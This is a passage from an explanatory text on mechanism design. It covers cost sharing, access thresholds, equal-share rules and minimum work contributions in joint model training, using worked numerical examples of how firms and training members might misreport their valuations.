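Information rents also cause losses when the private information is a cost. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) ask how a regulator should set prices and subsidies for a firm when only the firm knows its costs. The regulator must ensure that the firm does not lose money and has no reason to misreport its costs.

A simple version has a buyer who values a batch of training work at 10 and a seller whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The work is always worth doing, and would create an average surplus of 5. If the buyer offers a price of p, the seller accepts with probability p/10, so the buyer expects to gain

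$$\frac{p}{10}\,(10-p)$$

The buyer's average gain is largest at a price of 5, where it is 2.5. The seller refuses if its cost is above 5, so half the worthwhile trades are lost. The seller's information rent averages 1.25, so the total surplus is 3.75 instead of 5.

Raising the offer from 5 to 6 would bring in the tenth of sellers whose costs are between 5 and 6. Each would leave the buyer a gain of 4, so the buyer would gain 0.4 on average. But the buyer would also pay 1 more to the half of sellers who would have accepted 5, which costs it 0.5 on average. Asking for the seller's cost first wouldn't help, because sellers with low costs would overstate them.

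*The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* applies the same reasoning to pollution. When a company claims that its costs of cutting emissions are high, the regulator has to restrict it to a low level of activity, since otherwise every company would make that claim.

Unlike Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders, this buyer could get an efficient outcome without a subsidy by offering 10, which every seller would accept. But the seller would then get all of the surplus, and the loss arises because the buyer wants some of it.

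Baron and Myerson's regulator values both the consumers' gain and the firm's profit, but can give the profit less weight. If the buyer in the example valued each unit of the seller's profit at half a unit of its own, it would offer 6.7 and two thirds of the trades would go ahead. If it valued them equally, it would offer 10. A group has less freedom because it has to collect the money for such an offer from members whose valuations are also private.

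Some groups can't use payments at all. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) study Baron and Myerson's problem for a regulator who can neither pay the firm nor charge it. They give conditions under which the best policy is a price cap, which lets the firm choose any price up to a fixed maximum. The regulator then doesn't need a report of the firm's costs. In some cases, the best policy shuts out firms with high costs.

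## How does an access threshold make reports truthful?

The four firms can have truthful reports, voluntary participation and a balanced budget if they accept some inefficiency. An access threshold withholds the model from any firm that won't contribute a set amount, which is inefficient because an extra copy costs nothing.

### A fee fixed in advance

The simplest access threshold is a price fixed in advance, like the developer's price of 30 in an earlier example. If the price is f, only firms that report at least f pay it and get the model.

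| | Reports f or more | Reports less than f |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation above f | Gains v − f | Gains nothing |
| Valuation below f | Loses f − v | Loses nothing |

An honest firm always ends up in the better cell of its row. A false report can't lower the fee, and it either changes nothing or makes the firm miss a good purchase or make a bad one. This is true whatever the other firms report, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

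The coordinator only needs a yes or a no, so Firm 1 can buy the model without revealing that it would have paid 70.

The proof fails if a firm's own report can change the fee. Suppose a developer that has already built the model sets the fee at half the highest report. If everyone is honest, the fee is 35, but Firm 1 can cut it to 25 by reporting 50 instead of 70.

A fixed fee may also raise too little money. If the model costs 100, a fee of 34 brings in 102 from the firms with valuations of 70, 50 and 35. But if Firm 3 valued the model at 30 instead of 35, the coordinator would collect only 68. The coordinator can avoid this shortfall by buying the model only if at least three firms agree to pay, and charging nobody otherwise. This condition doesn't affect truthfulness because, given what the others report, a firm can still only get the model for 34 or not get it at all.

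A surplus is harder to deal with. If four firms each paid 34, the coordinator would have 36 left over, but returning 9 to each could give a firm a reason to overstate its valuation. Suppose Firm 4's valuation were 30. An honest report would keep it out, but by claiming 34 it would get the model and a refund, and pay only 25 for something worth 30 to it. To prevent this, the coordinator would have to lower the threshold along with the price.

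### Equal shares among those who stay

Under the equal-share rule, the coordinator offers the model to every firm at an equal share of the cost. If some firms refuse, it drops them, divides the cost among the rest and makes a new offer. It stops when every remaining firm accepts or none is left.

| Firms still in | Price if the model costs 100 | Who refuses | Price if it costs 120 | Who refuses |
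|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | Firm 4 | 30 | Firm 4 |
| 3 | 33.3 | Nobody | 40 | Firm 3 |
| 2 | | | 60 | Firm 2 |
| 1 | | | 120 | Firm 1 |

At a cost of 100, three firms pay 33.3 each and Firm 4 goes without a model worth 20 to it, so the group gains 55 instead of 75. At a cost of 120, Firm 4 refuses the first price, which is 10 more than the model is worth to it. This leads the other firms to drop out one after another, so nobody gets the model and the group loses the whole gain of 55.

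The coordinator can also collect sealed reports and work through the offers itself. It finds the largest number k such that k firms each report at least C/k, where C is the cost.

The rule is a special case of a method that Moulin and Shenker (1996) call the Shapley value mechanism in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*. The name comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing a joint cost. Under this formula, a member's share is the amount its arrival would add to the cost, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. When the model has a single fixed price, the first member to arrive adds the whole cost and the others add nothing. Each member is first in the same fraction of orders, so the shares are equal.

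### Why the price must only rise

Under the equal-share rule, a firm's price depends on how many other firms stay in, and its own report can affect that number. The rule is still truthful because the price never falls from one round to the next.

An honest firm drops out when the price rises above its valuation. If it instead exaggerated its valuation to stay in, it could only end up paying more than the model is worth to it, because the price never falls. If an honest firm would stay to the end, exaggerating would change nothing, since it already accepts every offer. Understating would either change nothing or make it drop out of a purchase from which it would have gained.

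If the price could fall as firms leave, a firm might gain by accepting a price above its valuation and waiting for others to leave. Suppose one server costs 40 and can handle two firms, and handling a third firm costs another 80. Three firms then pay 40 each, but two firms pay only 20 each. The firms' valuations are 100, 35 and 30. If everyone is honest, the second and third firms both refuse to pay 40. But if the third firm claims a valuation of 40, only the second leaves. The price drops to 20, and the third firm gains 10.

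Moulin and Shenker therefore require that no member's share rises when the group grows. Shapley's formula meets this condition if the cost is *submodular*, meaning the cost of adding a member never increases as the group grows. Suppose the model costs 60 plus 10 to connect each firm. Each firm then pays 30 in a group of three and 25 in a group of four, so no firm can gain by misreporting. Firm 4 still drops out, but this now wastes only 10, because the group saves the 10 it would have spent to connect that firm.

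The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose everyone knows that Firms 1 and 2 are large companies, and the coordinator charges them twice as much as the others. If the model costs 120, the first offers are 40, 40, 20 and 20. All four firms accept, and the group keeps the gain of 55 that equal shares would have lost. Firms still have no reason to misreport their valuations, because each firm's price can only rise as others leave, and because size is public knowledge instead of something the firms report. But unequal shares help only if size is a good guide to valuation. If Firm 2 were a large company with little use for the model, it would drop out at 40.

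### Why a coalition cannot gain

Firms that lie together cannot gain either, as long as they don't pay each other. Suppose some firms agree to lie, and the group that gets the model as a result includes at least one firm that would have been excluded if everyone had been honest. Under honest reporting, some member of this new group would have been the first to drop out. All the other members would still have been in at that point, so the price it refused would have been no higher than the price it pays in the new group. It is therefore paying more than its valuation. An honest firm would never do that, so this firm must be one of the liars, and it is worse off.

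Therefore, a lie that hurts none of the liars can't bring anyone new into the group. The group either stays the same or shrinks, and shrinking raises the price.

For example, at a cost of 100, Firms 1, 2 and 3 would each save 8.3 if Firm 4 claimed to value the model at 25, but Firm 4 would lose 5. This is an advantage over the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, under which Firm 2 could lie at no cost to itself and save Firm 1 its whole payment.

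Side payments can change whether a firm stays. If Firm 1 secretly paid Firm 4 a bribe of 6 to stay, Firm 4 would end up 1 better off and Firm 1 would end up 2.3 better off. Such a deal isn't necessarily bad for the group, since this one gives Firm 4 a model worth 20 to it and makes nobody worse off. At a cost of 120, a payment of 15 from Firm 1 to Firm 4 would save the whole purchase. But firms that expect bribes have a reason to refuse offers they would otherwise accept. For example, Firm 3 gains only 5 at a price of 30, and could threaten to leave unless Firm 1 paid it too.

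Moulin and Shenker also prove a converse for submodular costs. If a rule covers the cost exactly, resists manipulation by coalitions, never charges anyone more than their reported valuation, never pays anyone to take part, and always lets a member get access by reporting a high enough valuation, then it works like a series of rising offers with some formula for the shares. A group that wants these properties therefore only has to choose the formula.

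### How much can the group lose?

*Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (Dobzinski and Ovadia, 2018) gives a short proof that no truthful, voluntary rule that covers the cost can guarantee any positive fraction of the possible gain. Suppose a model costs 100 and two firms each value it at 100. The group gains 100 if both get it and nothing otherwise, so a rule with a guarantee must serve both. At least one of them has to pay something, say 50. If that firm's valuation were 25 instead, a truthful rule couldn't serve it, because its critical value would still be 50. Buying the model for the other firm alone would gain nothing, so the group would gain nothing when it could have gained 25.

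Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, use a different yardstick. The *social cost* of an outcome is the money spent on the good plus the valuations of everyone who goes without it:

$$\pi(S) = C(S) + \sum_{i \notin S} v_i$$

Here S is the set of members who get the good, and C(S) is zero if nobody does. The outcome with the lowest social cost is the efficient one, and two outcomes differ in social cost by the same amount as they differ in the group's gain. But the ratio of two social costs is more reliable for comparing outcomes than the ratio of two gains, because the lower social cost can't be close to zero when there is something substantial to lose.

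| Valuations | Cost of the model | Lowest social cost | Social cost under equal shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 50, 35, 20 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |
| 70, 50, 35, 20 | 120 | 120 | 175 | 1.46 |
| 119, 59, 39, 29 | 120 | 120 | 246 | 2.05 |

The last row is close to the worst case for four firms. Each firm values the model at 1 less than the price it faces. The fourth refuses to pay 30, the third 40, the second 60 and the first 120, so the group goes without a model it values at 246 in total.

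For n members and a fixed cost, the ratio can never exceed the harmonic number

$$H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n$$

which is 2.083 for four firms. The proof uses the same staircase of prices. Suppose k members get the model, and list the others from the highest valuation to the lowest. The first of them must value the model at less than C/(k+1), because otherwise k + 1 members could have shared the cost. The second must value it at less than C/(k+2), and so on. Adding the steps gives a social cost of at most C times Hₙ. If the valuations total less than C, the right decision is not to buy, and the equal-share rule never does.

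Four firms therefore always get at least a partial purchase if their valuations total 2.083 times the cost, or 250 for a model that costs 120. The original four firms' valuations total only 175. The required multiple grows slowly with the number of members, to 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000.

The ratio can be much lower if the cost grows with the group. Roughgarden and Sundararajan calculate that if the cost rises with the square root of the number of members, the ratio stays at about 2 regardless of the group's size. If every member adds the same amount to the cost, each pays the amount it adds and no efficiency is lost.

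### What exclusion is worth

Suppose the group can't exclude anyone, so either all four firms get the model or none do. The model costs 120, and three firms value it at 119 each while the fourth values it at 29. Equal charges would be 30 each, which is more than the model is worth to the fourth firm. If participation is voluntary, that firm can veto the purchase, and the group loses a model worth 386 in total. If the coordinator can exclude the fourth firm, the others pay 40 each and the group loses only the 29 that the model was worth to the excluded firm.

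Mazorra proves that unequal charges can't solve this. In an all-or-nothing rule that is truthful, voluntary and covers the cost, some member must pay at least an equal share, and that member's valuation might be just below that share. The worst-case ratio is therefore at least n − 1 + 1/n. This bound is 3.25 for four firms and about 99 for 100 members, compared with ratios of 2.083 and 5.2 for equal shares with exclusion.

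Exclusion also removes the large-group problem in the previous section's example, where 100 members each valued a model at either 0 or 100 and the model cost 2,500. Without exclusion, the group bought the model 1.6 per cent of the time under the best voluntary and self-financing rule. With the equal-share rule, the group buys it whenever at least 25 members have the high valuation, which is nearly always. Excluding the other members loses no value because they value the model at 0.

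This example is unusually favourable. If the low valuation were 20 instead of 0, and half the members had it, those 50 members would refuse the first price of 25. The group would then gain 2,500 instead of 3,500, which is still far better than making no purchase.

### Can another rule do better?

Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues (2018) show in *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* that, for an excludable good with a fixed cost, the equal-share rule has the lowest possible worst-case loss among truthful rules that use no lotteries, cover the cost exactly and treat members with equal reports equally. Truthful rules that may use lotteries, treat equals differently and balance the budget only approximately can reduce this loss by at most a constant factor.

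Massó, Nicolò and colleagues (2015), in *On Cost Sharing in the Provision of a Binary and Excludable Public Good*, let the rule collect more than the cost and count any surplus as a loss to the group. The equal-share rule is still the best available for two members, but not for three. With three members, its worst loss is five sixths of the cost, and they construct a truthful rule whose worst loss is four fifths. If the model costs 120, the new rule reduces the worst loss from 100 to 96.

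The better rule adjusts the prices slightly, with some odd results. Suppose three firms value the model at 84, 48 and 40. The rule gives access to the firms at 84 and 40 but not the one at 48. A firm can also lose access when everyone's valuation rises. Massó and colleagues show that the equal-share rule is optimal again if the designer rules out either of these oddities. A coordinator would find it hard to justify such results to the firm at 48 by pointing to an improvement of 4 in the worst case.

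Dobzinski and Ovadia offer another truthful rule, which combines VCG with an inflated cost. For a fixed-cost good, it picks members as if serving k of them cost C × Hₖ, and charges VCG payments on that basis. These payments always cover the true cost, and the social cost has the same worst-case bound as under equal shares. But the rule can collect more than the true cost. With valuations of 200, 59, 59 and 29 and a true cost of 120, it serves the first three firms and charges them 102, 41 and 41, or 184 in total. The equal-share rule serves the same three for 40 each. The advantage of the VCG-based rule is that it also works when members choose among several goods.

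A sponsor could reduce the worst-case loss by paying part of the cost. If it paid half of the 120, the first price would be 15 and all four of the original firms would accept. But they would also buy the model if each valued it at only 15, which would waste 60 because the model would cost 120 and be worth 60 to them in total. Roughgarden and Sundararajan show how to balance these two risks. For 1,000 members, a sponsor that paid 63 per cent of the cost could lower the bound on the ratio from 7.5 to about 4.5. A larger subsidy would raise the bound again.

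VCG also needs a sponsor to cover its deficit. Moulin and Shenker compare its worst deficit with the worst loss under Shapley's formula, and neither is always larger. In the four-firm example, the equal-share rule loses 20 against a VCG deficit of 100 for the cheaper model, and 55 against 105 for the more expensive one. Losses and deficits aren't quite comparable, because a deficit is money that somebody else pays, while a lost gain benefits nobody. Moulin and Shenker still prefer rules that balance the budget, partly because these rules resist manipulation by coalitions.

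### Members who invent partners

The proofs assume that each member reports only once. Suppose a model costs 120 and two firms value it at 100 and 50. The second firm refuses to pay an equal share of 60, the first refuses to pay the full 120, and they don't buy the model. But if the first firm registers a fictitious third firm that reports 50, each share falls to 40 and everyone accepts. The first firm pays 80 for its two identities and gains 20, while the second gains 10.

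The equal-share rule is therefore no longer dominant-strategy truthful if members can use false names. But inventing a partner can also leave a firm worse off. If the second firm's valuation were 70, the two firms would have shared the cost at 60 each without the fictitious partner, and the first would have gained 40. With the fictitious partner, it still pays 80 and gains only 20. If the first firm thinks the other's valuation is either 50 or 70, it should invent a partner only if 50 is more likely.

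Mazorra shows that, under a mild technical condition, a rule that gives nobody a reason to use false identities has a worst-case ratio of at least (n + 1)/2 if it is also truthful and voluntary, covers the cost, and doesn't depend on members' names or on chance. That minimum is 2.5 for four members and 50.5 for 100.

A simple rule achieves this bound. Each member pays half the cost if at least two are willing to, and a member on its own pays the full cost. A member gains nothing by inventing a partner, because the two identities together pay as much as one member buying alone. But the price doesn't fall when more members join. At a cost of 100, Firms 1 and 2 would pay 50 each, and Firms 3 and 4 would go without a model worth 55 to them. Under equal shares, the group loses only 20.

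A group may do better to keep the equal-share rule and tolerate false names. Mazorra proves that false names never raise the social cost above its level under honest reports, as long as members choose sensibly. A sensible member reports its true valuation under one identity. It reports at most half that valuation under a second identity and at most a third of it under a third, because higher reports could make it pay more in total than the model is worth to it.

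The false names can only lower the price that others face, so everyone who would have got the model without them still gets it. If the false names lead to a purchase that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the members' valuations at least cover what they pay, and therefore the cost, so the bound of Hₙ still holds. The member that invents a partner may end up worse off, but the other members never do.

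The result assumes that members get no value from a second copy and that they avoid any strategy that is sometimes worse, and never better, than some other strategy.

### Refundable offers

Under a provision threshold, each firm chooses its own contribution. In *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989), people offer money for something like a streetlight. A collector buys it if the offers cover the cost and returns the money if they don't. This works without excluding anyone.

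If the firms all know one another's valuations, they can get the model that they would have lost under the equal-share rule. Suppose the four firms' offers total exactly 120. If any firm cut its offer by 1, the purchase would fail, so each firm that pays less than its valuation has a reason to keep its offer unchanged.

There are other equilibria, including one in which everybody offers nothing. No firm can then gain by changing its offer, because none would pay 120 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this equilibrium out by considering only offers that remain sensible if the others occasionally make mistakes. A refundable offer below a firm's valuation costs nothing if the purchase fails and brings a gain if others unexpectedly offer enough. The remaining equilibria match the *core*, the set of outcomes that no group of members could improve on by breaking away with its own money.

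The core doesn't determine who should pay, since it includes both contributions of 48, 34, 24 and 14 and contributions of 70, 50, 0 and 0. The simple version also works only for a yes-or-no purchase. If a town can buy several streetlights, Bagnoli and Lipman's result requires repeated rounds of contributions and stricter assumptions about how people reason.

Their main assumption is that valuations are common knowledge. They show that a little uncertainty does limited harm in the yes-or-no case, but warn that private information may lead people to contribute too little. Like a bidder who has to pay its own bid, a firm gains nothing by offering its full valuation, so it will offer less. Suppose Firm 2 values the model at 50 and thinks the others' offers are equally likely to total anything between 70 and 120. An offer of b then succeeds with probability b/50. Firm 2 does best to offer 25,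 half its valuation. That offer fails half the time and gives an expected gain of 12.5.

The refund protects Firm 2 from paying for nothing, but Firm 2 still has a reason to offer too little because its offer sets the price. With an access fee of 34, Firm 2 would save nothing by understating its valuation.

Refunds also require a contribution that the collector can return. Zhang (2026), in *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment*, studies operators who must reserve computing capacity before they know whether a shared task will need it. They bear that cost even if too few others take part and the task fails. If success requires at least two contributors, everyone staying out is an equilibrium, since anyone who prepared alone would lose money. Larger rewards for success don't help, because a single operator still can't make the task succeed. Zhang suggests coordinating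 when operators join, or compensating them for preparation before the outcome is known.

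## What does a minimum work contribution do in joint model training?

Members of a training project who contribute computing work can't get it back if the project fails. But they can promise the work in advance, and the group can refuse the model to anyone who promises too little. Huang and colleagues analysed this rule in 2022 for groups that train a model for their own use without paying each other. They consider payments between members impractical because it is hard to say how much one member's work is worth to another.

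### How much training a member wants

A member's payoff from one round of training is θ ln(1 + √B), where B is the number of examples the group processes, minus A for each example that member processes. The square root, taken from earlier research, approximates how much one round of training improves a model.

A member also chooses how fast to run its processors. A higher speed f saves time but uses more energy, so processing one example costs

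$$A = \tfrac12\,\varphi\,\alpha\,C f^2 + \gamma\,\frac{C}{f}$$

Here C is the number of processor cycles per example, α depends on the chip, and φ and γ are the member's weights on energy and time. The speed that minimizes the unit cost is the cube root of γ/(φα), if the hardware can run at that speed. That speed doesn't depend on what other members do, so each member can work out its unit cost before deciding how many examples to process.

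One more example costs the member A and raises the value of the model to it by θ/(2√B(1 + √B)). The member wants the group to keep adding examples until these amounts are equal, which happens when the total reaches

$$\beta = \left(\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{\theta}{2A}}-\frac12\right)^2$$

Suppose three members each have a unit cost of 1 and plenty of data.

| | Valuation θ | Desired total β |
|---|---|---|
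| Member 1 | 220 | 100 |
| Member 2 | 180 | 81 |
| Member 3 | 144 | 64 |

A member doesn't care who processes the examples, except that it bears the cost of its own work. It therefore processes only the difference between the total it wants and the number the others already process.

### One member works and two ride free

If everyone gets the model regardless of their work, Member 1 processes 100 examples and the others process none. Members 2 and 3 do nothing because Member 1's work already gives them more training than they would do on their own. In equilibrium, Member 1 takes their work as given, so it can't do less in the hope that they will do more.

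Member 1's payoff is 427.5, the same as it would get by training alone. Member 2 values the model less but gets more, 431.6, because it does no work. The group also trains too little. If it counted all three valuations, which add up to 544, it would process 256 examples and raise the total payoff from 1,204 to 1,285.

More members work if data are scarce. If each member had only 70 examples, Member 1 would use all of them, Member 2 would add 11 to reach its desired total of 81, and Member 3 would still do nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that when no two members have the same β, there is exactly one equilibrium. In it, the members with the highest β use all their data, at most one member uses part of its data, and the rest do nothing. Two members can't both stop partway, because each would want the total to equal its own β.

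*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) derives the same behaviour from a standard formula for how fast training converges. A member contributes the amount of data it would use alone minus what the others contribute, so it may contribute nothing.

Both models assume that everyone's data are alike. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* drops this assumption and finds that there may be no equilibrium unless members choose at random. In one example, two members need a model that handles two kinds of case, but each mostly encounters a different kind. If each contributes one data point, they will usually cover both kinds. But it is also an equilibrium for one member to contribute nothing while the other keeps sampling until it finds the kind it rarely encounters. If that kind makes up 2 per cent of its data, this takes 50 data points on average.

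### Refusing the model to members who do too little

Now suppose the server refuses the model to members that promise fewer than t examples. If the others process B₋ₖ examples, doing the minimum is better than staying out when

$$B_{-k} \ge \left(e^{A_k t/\theta_k}-1\right)^2 - t$$

A member with a low valuation or a high unit cost therefore joins only if the others do enough.

With a minimum of 10, Members 2 and 3 process 10 examples each and Member 1 cuts its work from 100 to 80, so the total is still 100. Any minimum up to a third of 100 shifts work from Member 1 to the others without improving the model. A higher minimum improves it. At 40, each member processes 40 examples, and the group's total payoff rises to 1,230.

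The threat of refusal is weaker if a member can train a model alone. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) argue in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* that members of a federated project always have this option, whereas Huang and colleagues set a refused member's payoff to zero. Member 3 would get a payoff of 252 by training alone. If all three members contributed exactly the minimum, Member 3 would accept a minimum of up to about 535 examples if refusal left it with nothing, but only about 220 if it could train alone.

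### A pair that never settles

A minimum can also leave the group without an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues give an example with two members, a minimum of 20 and unit costs of 1. Member 1 has a valuation of 103.41 and wants a total of 45 examples. Member 2 has a valuation of 9.39 and will do the minimum only if Member 1 processes at least 35.

If Member 2 stays out, Member 1 processes 45 examples, which makes it worthwhile for Member 2 to join. But once Member 2 contributes 20, Member 1 needs to process only 25 to reach a total of 45. Member 2 then leaves, Member 1 goes back to 45, and the cycle starts again.

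Huang and colleagues solve this by removing members. The server searches for an equilibrium by adjusting the work of the one member that may process an amount between the minimum and its full dataset. If there is no equilibrium, the search stops at a point where a tiny change in that member's work makes some others switch between joining and leaving. The server then removes the one with the lowest β and searches again. It eventually finds an equilibrium among the remaining members.

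In the example, the server removes Member 2, and Member 1 processes 45 examples for a payoff of 166.2. Member 2 would now gain 0.7 by rejoining and doing the minimum, so the outcome is stable only because the server keeps it out.

### Five contributors or ninety-one

Huang and colleagues simulated groups of 20, 50 and 100 members. "High-quality" members had valuations between 50 and 100, and "low-quality" members had valuations of at most 10 and, on average, higher unit costs. Each member had between 30 and 150 examples. For each group, the server used the minimum contribution that gave the highest total payoff. The table shows the average number of contributors over 100 runs.

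| Members | High-quality share | Contributors without a minimum | Contributors with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3.41 | 17.02 |
| 50 | 50% | 4.52 | 45.22 |
| 100 | 0% | 1.53 | 93.47 |
| 100 | 25% | 4.57 | 87.49 |
| 100 | 50% | 5.28 | 91.19 |
| 100 | 100% | 6.30 | 100 |

Without a minimum, making the group five times as large added fewer than two contributors. Nearly everyone contributed when there was a minimum, and the group processed up to nine times as many examples. Adding some high-quality members to a group that had none raised the best minimum from about 10 examples to more than 30, so some low-quality members left and the total number of contributors fell.

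The number of contributors is a better measure of how evenly the group shares the work than of efficiency. In groups with 10 per cent high-quality members, the minimum achieved about 92 per cent of the highest possible total payoff. The plan with the highest payoff had the fewest contributors of all the schemes compared, because it made some of the high-quality members do the work for everyone.

Huang and colleagues also trained small image classifiers. After 100 rounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the groups with a minimum reached accuracies 43 to 56 per cent higher than those without one. The groups with a minimum processed far more examples in each round, so training the others for longer might close part of the gap.

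All of these results assume that the server knows each member's valuation, unit cost and data size. In practice, the members would have to report them.

### Passing the work to someone else

Huang and colleagues leave truthful reporting to future work. Their intuition is that a member that exaggerates its valuation will have to do more work, while one that understates it too much risks removal. They suggest adjusting the minimum contribution based on what is known about the distribution of valuations, to balance truthfulness against efficiency.

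The three-member example shows that a member can raise its payoff by moderately understating its valuation. Without a minimum contribution, an honest Member 1 processes 100 examples and gets a payoff of 427.5. If it reports a valuation of 170 instead of 220, it appears to want a total of 76 examples, and Member 2 seems to want the most training. The server then assigns 81 examples to Member 2 and none to Member 1. The model is slightly worse, but Member 1's payoff rises to 506.6. Member 2 loses 98 and Member 3 loses 14, so the group's total payoff falls.

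Member 1 could achieve the same by overstating its cost, because the server's assignment depends only on the ratio θ/A. Reporting a valuation of 220 and a unit cost of 1.29 gives the same ratio as reporting a valuation of 170 and a unit cost of 1. Member 1 could also claim to have hardly any data.

Member 2 can respond with its own understatement. If it reports 160, the work goes back to Member 1, but the server now requests only 76 examples. Each further round of understatement would leave the group with a worse model.

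When Huang and colleagues varied one member's valuation in simulations, that member's assigned work sometimes jumped as its place in the ranking changed. A member just above such a jump can avoid a lot of work by slightly understating its valuation.

A minimum makes the lie less profitable. Suppose the coordinator fixes it before anyone reports. (If the server calculates it from the reports, members may also lie to change it.)

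| Minimum | Work if all are honest | Member 1's payoff | Work if Member 1 reports 170 | Member 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 0, 0 | 427.5 | 0, 81, 0 | 506.6 |
| 10 | 80, 10, 10 | 447.5 | 10, 61, 10 | 496.6 |
| 20 | 60, 20, 20 | 467.5 | 20, 41, 20 | 486.6 |
| 27 | 46, 27, 27 | 481.5 | 27, 27, 27 | 479.6 |
| 40 | 40, 40, 40 | 505.8 | 40, 40, 40 | 505.8 |

For each example added to the minimum, an honest Member 1 does two fewer examples, because the other two members each do one more. A lying Member 1 has to do one more itself. The gain from lying is therefore 79 with no minimum and shrinks by 3 for each example added, reaching zero at a minimum of about 26.3.

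With a minimum of 27 examples or more, Member 1 can't get anyone else to do more work by lying. Members 2 and 3 already do only the minimum, and the three minimums add up to at least the 81 examples that Member 2 wants. By understating its valuation, Member 1 can only reduce its own work, which makes the model worse by more than the saved work is worth. Members 2 and 3 have no reason to lie either, because a false report can't take their work below the minimum and could only give them more work or leave them without the model.

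Honesty is therefore an equilibrium in this example if the minimum is above 26.3, but it isn't a dominant strategy. Suppose the minimum is 27 and Member 3 reports 200 instead of 144. Member 1 can then pass work to Member 3 by reporting 170, which raises its payoff from 481.5 to 490.6. The required minimum also depends on the members' true valuations. If Member 2's valuation were 200 instead of 180, the minimum would have to be about 30 to keep Member 1 honest.

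### When exaggeration pays

The other half of Huang and colleagues' intuition can also fail. In their two-member example, an honest Member 1 processes 45 examples because the server removes Member 2. Suppose Member 1 reports a valuation of 124.83 instead of its true 103.41. Its desired total then appears to be 55, so the server can assign 35 examples to Member 1 and 20 to Member 2, which is just enough to keep Member 2 in.

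Exaggerating gets Member 1 a better model for less work and raises its payoff from 166.2 to 185.3. Member 2 roughly breaks even. The lie harms nobody, because it lets Member 1 commit to the amount of work Member 2 needs to see.

Both kinds of lie depend on members doing the work the server announces. Once Member 2 has joined, Member 1 would like to cut its own work from 35 to 25. In the three-member example without a minimum, Member 1 would like to add 19 examples of its own after passing the main job to Member 2. This would raise its payoff slightly, to 508.5, if Member 2 didn't cut back. Huang and colleagues argue that members will follow the announced plan because it is an equilibrium, but a plan based on false reports is usually an equilibrium only for members who match those reports.

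Bornstein and colleagues identify the same weakness in rules that require each member to use as much data as it would alone. The server must calculate this amount from the member's reported cost. In their model, a member that claims four times its true cost halves the amount required of it. They note that earlier schemes to reward contributions, including Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan's, assumed members would be honest with the server.

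### The same work for everyone

Truth becomes a dominant strategy if the coordinator removes the members' influence over how much anyone works. It fixes an amount b in advance, and every member either processes exactly b examples or doesn't get the model. When m members take part, joining is worthwhile for a member if

$$\frac{\theta}{A} \ge \frac{b}{\ln\left(1+\sqrt{bm}\right)}$$

The coordinator starts with everyone, drops the members whose reported ratio is too low, and repeats the test for the smaller group. With b set at 40, the required ratio rises as members leave:

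| Members still in | Examples processed | Required ratio θ/A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 120 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 80 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 40 | 20.1 |

Members 1, 2 and 3 easily pass. A fourth member with a ratio of 15 would drop out, because its share of the work would cost slightly more than the model is worth to it.

This procedure is truthful for the same reason as the equal-share rule for money, and it resists coalitions in the same way. As members leave, the model gets worse while the required work stays the same, just as the price rises under the equal-share rule. An offer that a member should refuse therefore never improves later.

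As with a fixed fee, the coordinator only needs a yes or a no from each member. It can ask, "Would you process 40 examples if three others did the same?" This also works if members can train alone, because a larger group offers a better model for the same work, so each member still has a minimum group size at which it would join.

The drawback is that members can't do more than the fixed amount even if they want to. In Huang and colleagues' two-member example, an amount of 20 would still be too much for Member 2, while Member 1 would be limited to 20 examples instead of 45, and its payoff would fall from 166.2 to 155.8. Letting Member 1 do more would again allow members to lie about who wants to do the extra work.

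Some practitioners already favour roughly equal work. Kuo and colleagues list unequal contributions among the obstacles from their interviews, and the remedy they list for it is to require members to bring similar amounts of training data.

### Different amounts without money

Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, found a truthful rule that lets members contribute different amounts. In their model, members collect data at a private cost and exchange them in pairs, one for one. If one member has collected 50 examples and another 80, each gives the other 50. A member that collects less therefore receives less.

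Each member reports how much data they would want under different conditions, which depends on their costs and benefits. The coordinator then raises everyone's amount together until one member would rather stop, fixes that member's amount, and continues with the rest.

With the same payoffs as before, the three members would each collect 67 examples and have access to all 202. Member 3 stops first, but it is willing to collect many more examples than it would alone because each one brings in two more from the others. Members 1 and 2 could continue without it, but they already have more data than they would want to collect as a pair. The total is about twice that of the equilibrium without a minimum, and the group's payoff is 1,279, close to the maximum of 1,285.

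Member 1 can no longer gain by reporting 170, because that report changes nothing. If it reports 120, it becomes the first to stop, and everyone collects 56 examples. Member 1 then collects 12 fewer examples but loses access to 35, and its payoff falls from 531.5 to 523.7.

Hakim and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the coordinator can make members contribute exactly the assigned amounts. The same holds if each member's assigned amount is only the minimum it must contribute for access, provided that extra contributions earn no extra data. They note that a rule based on the equilibrium when everyone shares everything would not be truthful. Joint training without a minimum is not truthful either.

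If the coordinator can only recommend how many examples each member collects, a member can again gain by lying. In one example, Member 1 gains 100 if it has at least 10 examples, Member 2 gains 20 if it has at least 8, and each example costs 1 to collect. Under honest reports, the coordinator recommends that Member 1 collect 6 examples and Member 2 collect 4, and Member 1's payoff is 94. If Member 1 claims to have no use for data, the coordinator recommends 0 and 8. Member 1 then collects 5 examples anyway and exchanges them for 5 of Member 2's, which raises its payoff to 95.

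This solution doesn't carry over directly to federated learning, where members keep their data and train one model together. In Hakim and colleagues' setting, members hand over their data and each pursue their own task. A federated coordinator would have to find a way to give members that work less a correspondingly worse model.

### What money would add

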